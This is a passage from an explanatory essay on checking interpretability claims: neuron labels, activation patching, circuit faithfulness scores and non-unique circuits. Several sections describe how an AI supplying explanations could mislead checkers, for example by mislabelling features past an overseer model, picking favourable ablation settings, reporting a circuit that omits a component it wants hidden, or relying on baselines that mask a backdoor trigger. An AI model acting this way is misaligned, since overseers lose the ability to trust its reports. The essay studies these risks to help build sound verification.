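The labels given to the random networks' features could still be correct. A random network is useless at predicting text, but the numbers it computes still depend on the words it receives. It can easily have a feature that is active only on the word "because", and "the word 'because'" would then be a correct label. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. The scores did not reflect this difference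 between the random and trained networks.

The result also leaves open why random networks have such tidy features. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may pass on structure already present in text, which an autoencoder can then separate, or may add some of this structure itself. They found some support for both ideas in small artificial examples.

People usually read a label to find out what a network has learned to do, but a high score alone can't establish that. A checker can also run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network and see how much better the real one does. If a label for an abstract feature in a late layer scored higher than any feature of the random copy, that would be better evidence than either score alone. But this comparison tests what the network learned, and would not expose a label that is too broad.

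### Who does the scoring

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 both wrote the labels and predicted the activity from them, and Heap and colleagues also used one model for both tasks. The model can't simply approve its own labels, because its predictions have to match the neuron's actual activity.

When the same model writes and scores a label, the score measures how useful the label is to that model. If the model takes "words related to pizza" to mean a list of ingredients in both roles, the label will score well even if most people would read it differently. A scorer from a different developer would catch some of these cases, and some labels can be tested without a model. Huang and colleagues used a simple program to test labels about spelling, partly because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in its tokens and made most of its mistakes on those labels.

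A scorer that cooperates with the supplier is a more serious problem, because the check is then no longer independent. In a 2025 experiment, models instructed to mislabel features produced labels that scored close to reference labels, and an overseer model flagged none of them. This is evidence that a supplier could do the same, but the models were following instructions, so it doesn't indicate whether suppliers tend to.

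Some newer systems let the supplier see how well its label fits and try again. OpenAI had already found that scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activity on them. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents propose hypotheses, split a neuron's behaviour into separate components if it seems to do several things, and revise the explanation after comparing it with the activity. An honest supplier should write better labels this way. However, a label adjusted to fit certain text will score well on that text, so the checker needs to keep back some text that the supplier has never seen. Including near misses, like "bus stop", in that text would also make overbroad labels easier to catch.

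### Labelling what a neuron does to the output

Some recent work starts instead with what a neuron contributes to the model's answer. An active neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its own value and adds the result to the activation at its position. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use a tool called the J-lens to interpret that fixed list, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

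One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It makes the word "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, so the neuron looks incoherent to someone who studies only what makes it active. An existing automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John. Its effect on the output, however, is fairly simple. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

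*Part 2* of the same work tests whether such descriptions are good enough to use. It chooses neurons by what makes them active and what they add to the output, sometimes using an agent built on Claude, and then uses them to detect harmful text in models whose parameters are public. The chosen neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The same neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models altered by further training.

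A checker can measure these results without trusting whoever described the neurons. If a supplier says a neuron detects harmful text, the checker can run it on text that people have already sorted and count the mistakes. But the neuron may respond to something that merely tends to occur in harmful text, such as angry language. It would then miss harmful text with a polite tone, and the checker would discover this only if they thought to include such text in the test.

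### Are most neurons simple after all?

Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 project, now believes that neurons are much easier to understand than that project suggested. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons track one main concept, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis".

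Researchers had long believed that networks run out of neurons and so store unrelated concepts in the same ones, an idea they call superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and decided that the neuron detected V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

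It is easy to invent a description that fits any two examples after seeing them, so the last four examples are better evidence than the first two. The label "V shapes" implies that a fox will activate the neuron and a snail's shell won't, and either prediction could have been wrong. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active on words with "pr", on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words too. This is a good check because anyone can repeat it with a standard program that is independent of the model and of whoever labelled the neuron.

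Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He blames the old design and weak tools for most of the confusion. For language models, he relied on modern AI tools. He estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

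The equivalent figure from 2023 was 1.7%, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two numbers are not comparable. One is for GPT-2 XL and the other is for a much newer and larger model. Cammarata also estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. That is a fairer comparison, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, but having one main meaning is probably an easier standard to meet than a high simulation score.

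How much easier depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata allows a neuron to have offshoots, which he thinks it grows during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as a single concept that has spread. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. Both can be right about the facts, because the history of the "iy" neuron may explain how its meanings are connected without making the next one easier to guess.

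A better way to settle this is to test whether the descriptions predict anything. In November 2026 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions, and the tests include simulation, recognising text that activates a neuron, and making up new inputs for it. They report that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Making up new inputs is the most interesting test for a checker, because an overly broad label will lead to inputs that don't activate the neuron.

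Cammarata also compares interpreting a network to doing a crossword, in which every answer you fill in restricts the others. If he is right, a false label would be hard to keep up in a nearly complete map of the network, because it would clash with the labels of the neurons it connects to. This could help someone who doesn't trust the supplier, but only if they test the connections between neurons in the network itself. An AI that supplies the whole map can make false labels consistent with one another.

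Nanda suggests that even if every label were correct, someone reading the labels separately could miss what neurons do in combination. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks.

Many neurons work together, and their number grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token, so anyone following one of its predictions label by label would have about twenty times as much to read.

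## Causal interventions and how a passed test can mislead

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a number, x, and it has three neurons. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always 0. The network multiplies these three values by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so the output is x. For an input of 5, the neurons are 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5.

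Someone who only watched this network would see the first neuron match the output on every input. The label "holds the number about to be output" would get a perfect simulation score. But the network multiplies that neuron by 0, so setting it to 100 doesn't change the output, while setting the third neuron to 100 changes the output to 100. The two neurons look identical until someone intervenes on them, and one run with each neuron changed is enough to tell them apart.

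Researchers cannot easily tell what a component of a language model does from the weights, so they intervene on the model. Different kinds of intervention test different claims.

### From removing a part to testing a whole hypothesis

In ablation, the simplest intervention, the researcher overwrites a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the input and sees how the output changes. If a supplier claims that GPT-2 small can't find "Mary" without a certain head, and the model still finds it after someone ablates that head, the claim is false. The model may still use the head when it is intact, because otherwise idle components can take over when another fails. Wang and colleagues found such backups for the name-mover heads. A drop in performance only weakly supports a label, since a damaged model can fail for many reasons.

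Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to check neuron labels, tests a more specific prediction. Suppose a supplier says that a component carries a landmark's location. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces that component's activation with the one it has on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the claim is right, the model should answer "Paris" instead of "Rome". If it still answers "Rome", either the component doesn't carry the location or other components also carry it.

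An interchange intervention is the same operation, used to test whether the network follows a proposed algorithm. For the Mary and John sentence, the algorithm might record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then output the name from the other place. In "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name came second, so the answer is the first name, "Mary". If the sentence opened with "John and Mary" instead, the recorded value would be "first". If a researcher copies that value into the original sentence's run, the algorithm outputs the second name, "John". A network that follows the algorithm should make the same mistake, which few false descriptions would predict. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, measure how often the network and the algorithm agree after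 such swaps, and call this interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 100% would make the algorithm a faithful account of the network only for the swaps tested.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. The tester specifies which components matter and what each one passes on, then replaces activations throughout the network with their values on other inputs, chosen so that the swaps should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Their output on the Mary and John sentence should then be interchangeable with their output on a sentence about Tom and Anna, as long as the repeated name is in the same place. Components that the hypothesis leaves out can take their values from any sentence. If performance drops,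 the hypothesis is missing something. This hypothesis would probably fail to some extent, because those heads also pass on the name's identity.

In its strict form, causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, left such tests out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, and then go through the layer's neurons or skip them. That makes 26 routes through each layer and about 95 quadrillion through all 12 layers, before counting word positions.

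### How much behaviour a circuit keeps

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the Mary and John circuit comes from a cheaper test, whose score is a ratio:

faithfulness = (right name's lead over the wrong name with the rest ablated) ÷ (the same lead in the full model) × 100%

The full model's average lead was 3.56 logits, so the circuit's was about 3.1. That makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit's lead was larger than the model's, and a score below 0% would mean that the wrong name was ahead.

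The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices an experimenter must make, including which units to ablate, at which word positions, and what to replace their values with. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, sparing each circuit head only at the word positions where the circuit needs it. When Miller and colleagues instead cut individual connections between components, the scores rose substantially. Scores were lower when they used values from other sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every word position. The circuit is a set of connections at particular positions, so cutting the other connections while respecting those positions fits the hypothesis best. That method gave a median score well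 over 100%. Miller and colleagues think that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang's team much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

The score also depends on smaller details. It rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, and it was higher for one order of the two names than for the other. The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose the full model leads by 4 logits on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit leads by 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. The other order gave much higher scores on their task, where a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it matches the model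 badly on many sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly decides what the circuit is supposed to do. One of their examples is a tiny network compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries each character's position to a later component. Overwriting that connection with zeros destroys the positions and breaks the program, so the connection appears to belong to the circuit. But the positions are the same for every input, so the program still works if the connection is overwritten with values from another input, and the connection then appears unnecessary. Earlier researchers had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the first answer, and all three made mistakes. When Miller and colleagues set the methods to cut connections and scored them against the second answer, all three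 scored perfectly.

Both answers are right, but for different tasks. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the supplier says how it ablated the network. Even an honest supplier's circuit can score poorly if the checker uses a different ablation method.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A component often carries several kinds of information, so researchers may patch only one direction within its activation. They measure how far each of two activations extends along that direction, then shift one along it to match the other. Makelov and colleagues use their three-neuron network to show how this can mislead.

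An input of 1 puts the neurons at (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 puts them at (5, 0, 5). We patch the first input towards the second along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two neurons.

1. The activation for 1 extends 1/√2 along this direction, and the activation for 5 extends 5/√2.
2. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying the direction by it gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
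4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, which would normally count as evidence that the direction carries the input. But the third neuron is still at 1, and it is the only neuron that carries the input to the output in a normal run.

| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
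| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, first neuron patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, second neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, third neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, mixed direction patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron causally disconnected, because no value it takes can affect the output. They call the second neuron dormant, because it could affect the output but has the same value, 0, on every real input. Patching either neuron alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the mixed direction changes it because the first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch moves half of that difference into the second neuron, which the network then multiplies by 2. No input could produce the resulting values (3, 2, 1), since the second neuron is always 0 without the patch.

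### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in the Mary and John task. The S-inhibition heads send the position of the repeated name to the name-movers, and the layer 8 neurons lie between the two groups. Wang and colleagues had found that these neurons contribute little to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons, but their combined output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the dimensions in which they can vary (three-quarters) are causally disconnected.

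The researchers found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction step by step so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible in the intended way. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, so a successful patch would make the model favour "John" over "Mary". The test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences. The main score was the percentage by which the patch cut the right name's lead. A score over 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average. They ran the same search on the activation that layer 8 passes to the next layer.

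| Part patched | Cut in the right name's lead | Share of answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

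Patching all the neurons slightly increased the correct name's lead, so as a group they don't transmit the position. But patching one direction within them cut the lead by almost half.

The researchers checked for the illusion by splitting this direction into a connected part and a disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. Removing the disconnected part should make little difference if the direction is genuine, but it took away most of the effect. They also compared how much each part varied between sentences. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did, as expected if the connected part were close to dormant.

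In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues gave random weights to a stand-in for the layer's neurons, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Whether such a direction exists therefore seems to depend on where the layer is in the network, not on what the layer has learned. They expect to find one in most unused layers between two components that communicate.

The search in the activation after layer 8 went better. Everything earlier layers computed at that word position passes through this activation, so a patch there can't create a second route alongside the real one. Removing the disconnected part (here, the part the name-movers can't read) made little difference, and the direction closely resembled the one the name-movers are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks like this one and checking the result with other kinds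 of test.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that follows this advice and does not choose directions by their effect. It sorts directions into groups that carry as little information about one another as possible. In the three-neuron network, this should keep the first and third neurons together, because they always have the same value. Patching them together gives the right output through the pathway the network normally uses.

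Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In several layers, patching a direction in the layer's neurons changed the model's answer about a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, although patching all of the layer's neurons had a negligible effect. They also showed that these patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small permanent change to one layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers had been able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. If a supplier claims that layer 20 stores the Eiffel Tower's location, and supports the claim by editing that layer until the model answers "Rome", the edit might have worked even if the claim were false.

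### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network arranges information, and that a good method should find them. They point out that activations nearly always vary in some ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

They support this with the three-neuron network, where the third neuron is clearly the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose effects on the output cancel, and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching 1 towards 5 along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8, so the right direction seems to fail the check.

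The output of 1.8 depends on the length of the connected part, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues use it at that length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Stretching the connected part to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the right direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the parts, but they expect rescaling to make the failure worse.

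The illusory direction then passes as well, because this network has a single output and all directions that affect that output have the same connected part, apart from its length and sign. Without the stretching, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the right one. With or without it, the check can't separate a good direction from a bad one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the check doesn't define an illusion. The check should be more informative for the neurons of layer 8, whose output has 768 numbers.

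Makelov and colleagues had conceded part of this. In rotated coordinates, the mixed direction takes over the role of the third neuron, so calling it illusory is partly a matter of convention. They think the convention is reasonable in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix different components. They also considered whether the neurons of layer 8 might contain two real position signals that cancel each other out. That would fit the results, but they doubt that strong signals would often cancel so precisely, and the experiment with random weights makes this explanation less likely.

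Another objection is that the effect is small. The patch in layer 8's neurons switched only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage cut in the lead can sound impressive when nothing has happened. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the lead has fallen by half. This is a fair warning, but GPT-2 small doesn't start so close to even. Its average lead on these sentences was about 3.3 logits, and cutting that by 46.7% takes "Mary" from about 27 times as probable as "John" to about 6 times. Several heads together send the position, so Makelov and colleagues wouldn't expect changing one component to switch the answer.

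Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger for the experiments on facts, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. To pass that test, a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact. A supplier who demonstrates a direction only on the example used to find it gives equally little evidence that it works more generally.

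The two groups mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about how to describe the direction in the neurons. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, that direction again switched about 4% of answers, while a direction in the activation after layer 8 switched 70%. Someone checking a supplier's claim doesn't need to resolve the disagreement, because a successful patch shows only that the network can respond to a direction. They need separate evidence to determine whether the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

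### When a part does more than the whole

Patching along the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine cut the correct name's lead by 140.7%. Patching the whole activation cut it by only 123.6%, even though the activation includes that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and finds that the excess comes largely from the way researchers train the direction.

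If one splits an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others move the output back. In the three-neuron network, patching the whole activation from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the output. The illusory direction also adds 4, so the other directions together add nothing. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, the direction with the largest effect adds about 8.3, which would take the output to 9.3 when the right answer is 5. The directions perpendicular to it would together subtract 4.3. A method that always favors a larger effect will move towards the 8.3 direction, although no part of the network's normal computation adds that much.

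Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as changing the input. DAS with its usual training objective exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3 times the full effect. When they trained from the same starting directions but aimed for the full effect instead of the largest possible one, the median result differed from the full effect by 3%.

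In six smaller models, copying only the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared. In one of these models, which judged a film after reading a review, copying the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in a middle layer moved the verdict by 9% of the full effect, while copying only the learned direction moved it by 86%. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect even though the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small, but a supplier could present any of them as evidence that the network uses that place, when it may not.

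Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching every learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. This takes at most five patched runs for each pair of test inputs, with no further training, and it works however the supplier found the direction. It takes much less computation than searching for the direction did, and the checker can do it without the supplier's help. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect, so the illusory direction in the three-neuron network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The comparison would also mark the direction after layer 8 as inflated, although there is good evidence that it is close to the one the name-movers read.

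### Who sets up the test

A supplier that both writes the explanation and runs the tests can mislead a reader without reporting any false numbers. Miller and colleagues list options for ablating a circuit that give 384 combinations. Some of these make little sense, but the experimenter also has to choose a measure of performance. A supplier could try every combination and report the one that scores closest to 100%. An honest supplier does the same on a smaller scale if it tries a few and stops when it gets a satisfying score.

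The baseline, the value that replaces an ablated component's output, can easily hide what the component does. Replacing the output with its average over the test inputs removes only what varies among those inputs. Suppose a component makes a model write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain company, and every test prompt mentions that company. The component is active on every prompt, so its average output still triggers the behavior. The model keeps writing insecure code, and the component looks irrelevant. Including prompts without the company in the average would expose the component's role, but a checker who doesn't know about the trigger has no particular reason to include them.

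The choice of inputs can mislead in simpler ways. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training sentences contain only a few names, so a direction may look good on those names and fail on others. Testing on new names would reveal this overfitting, but new inputs would not expose every bad direction. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction gives the right output for every possible pair of numbers, so more test inputs would only make it look more convincing.

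The supplier has the most freedom in choosing the subspace, because an activation contains infinitely many directions and DAS will find one with a large effect even in places the network doesn't use. (Editing a text translation of an activation and converting it back into numbers raises the same problem, since the conversion determines which directions change.) A checker can ask for the same patch on the whole component, a test Makelov and colleagues ran on the neurons of layer 8, and be suspicious if the effect disappears.

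These safeguards give less protection if the supplier also helped build or train the network. Makelov and colleagues mention 2023 work in which Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit into a trained model to fool interpretability methods. An intervention on such a model would accurately measure a network that someone had set up to produce that result.

For an ordinary network, the checker can take over most of the choices. The supplier first names a component and says what it does. The checker then draws the test inputs, chooses the baseline and runs the swaps. The runs need little compute, but choosing them well requires some knowledge of the network, and more than one circuit may still pass.

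## Different circuits that pass the same tests

Suppose someone adds two whole numbers and keeps only the total, 100. A supplier claims that the numbers were 83 and 17. Adding them confirms that they make 100, and a pair with any other total would fail. But 60 and 40 would also pass, so the check can't show which numbers the person used.

Incompatible explanations can pass many of the tests used on circuits. An explanation is identifiable if it passes the accepted tests and every incompatible explanation fails them. Unlike faithfulness, which concerns one explanation at a time, identifiability depends on what else would have passed. A circuit that can't produce the behaviour will fail when run alone, so running it alone can be a sound test of whether its parts are enough. This doesn't establish that the network produces the behaviour in the same way, because circuits that contradict one another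 can all pass.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameter values can be determined from data. They count two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A short summary and a detailed account of one mechanism are therefore compatible.

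When several circuits pass the same tests, the AI supplying the explanation can choose which one to report. If 50 circuits pass and ten of them leave out a component that the AI would prefer nobody to examine, it can report one of those ten with that circuit's true score.

### Two readings of a small network

XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This invented network computes it with two neurons:

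- First neuron = 3 × first input + 4 × second input.
- Second neuron = 7 × first input + 6 × second input − 6, or 0 if that is negative.
- Output = first neuron − second neuron. An output above 1 means the answer is 1, and anything lower means 0.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
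| 1, 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

One interpretation is that the first neuron detects whether at least one input is 1 (a value of 3 or more) and the second detects whether both are (a value of 7), so the network answers "at least one, but not both". Another is that the first neuron encodes the second input (a value of 4 or more), the second neuron encodes the first input (a value of 1 or more), and the last step checks whether the two inputs differ. Both interpretations fit every row of the table, but they place the computation in different parts of the network.

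Patching can distinguish the two explanations. We give the network the inputs 1 and 0, but copy in the first neuron's value from a run on 0 and 1. The neurons' values are now 4 and 1, the output is 3, and the answer is still 1. "At least one, but not both" predicts this, because at least one input was 1 in each run. The other reading predicts 0, because both neurons would indicate a 1. The first reading also predicts the result of every other swap of a single neuron, so this stronger test rules out only the other reading.

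### Counting every explanation

Even strong tests can leave many possible explanations of a trained network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

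They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for places that could implement it. They required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They tried only two algorithms, although there are 56 formulas for XOR of a suitable depth. Both had perfect mappings onto the network, 159 in total, not counting any that a broader mapping already covered.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was right, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should be enough to rule an explanation out.

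XOR has only four different inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Language models also do many things at once, which might allow fewer alternative explanations. The same experiments offer some support for this, since the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates, up to about four. They still found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, but those layers had only three neurons each.

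### When the mapping does the computing

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs a mapping, which is a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. For the invented XOR network, a few cut-off values were enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) considers mappings that can be any function. With these, almost any algorithm matches almost any network, so a successful match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. In the paper's experiments, flexible mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

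A flexible mapping can succeed like this because it can do the computation itself. For example, a mapping that can compute XOR could translate the two unprocessed XOR inputs into "exactly one input is 1", and the explanation would pass the test even though only the mapping had performed that step. A linear mapping can't compute XOR, because it can only multiply activations by fixed weights and add them up. With only linear mappings allowed, the test can again rule out some explanations.

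Under this restriction, a true explanation will fail the test if the network stores a variable in a non-linear form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this problem, which most work in this area avoids by assuming that networks store information linearly. Linear mappings do not guarantee a unique explanation either, since the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in their three-neuron network was also linear. As with feature labels, a comparison with a randomised copy of the network can help, because a mapping that also scores well on that copy is probably performing the computation itself.

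### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers compare samples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and it has to supply the sixth. Four sets of prompts each used words of a different rarity, and a fifth set mixed them. An automated method went through the model's connections one by one and removed each connection if doing so barely changed the output. Three runs on each set of prompts, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

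Repeated runs on words of the same rarity produced circuits that differed almost as much as the circuits for rare and common words did. A difference between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism. In the largest model, two circuits for the same rarity shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for different rarities.

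The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. Some connections appeared only in circuits for words of one rarity. Adding these to the connections that all the circuits shared improved accuracy on words of that rarity, but accuracy on other words improved 81 to 97% as much. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of prompts were almost as accurate as the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method samples from a family of interchangeable circuits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

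They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to use one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these networks, ablation had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts. The circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than circuits from repeated runs for the same rule did, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

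Even in the copying task, the 75 circuits mostly shared the heads that do the copying and differed in the connections around them. Removing any one circuit cut the model's accuracy to less than 0.5%, so the remaining connections couldn't do the task.

### Are the alternatives interchangeable?

The circuits differ far more if the method varies as well. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task and varied seven of the analyst's choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation, the score and the threshold for circuit size. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk AI systems work.

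The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) was that many components, mainly in early layers, produced the behaviour. The next most common (28.5%) was that a few components, mainly in late layers, produced it. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. Fixing the score, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs with different statements.

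Circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, explains much of this. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they pointed to, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the discovered circuits contain some information about the model.

Mahale considers the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues the strongest objection to this study. If all the circuits do the same thing, it matters less that their descriptions vary. To answer it, Mahale measured how often two circuits were both right or both wrong on the same example. They agreed 60% of the time, which is about what chance would produce given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

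Bayat Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement, 78 to 93%, for their four larger models, but their circuits were right on roughly 88 to 96% of prompts, so two circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79 to 92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their better evidence is that connections found for one set of words helped with the others, and swapping the model's activations between prompts with rare and common words worked as well as swapping them between prompts of the same kind.

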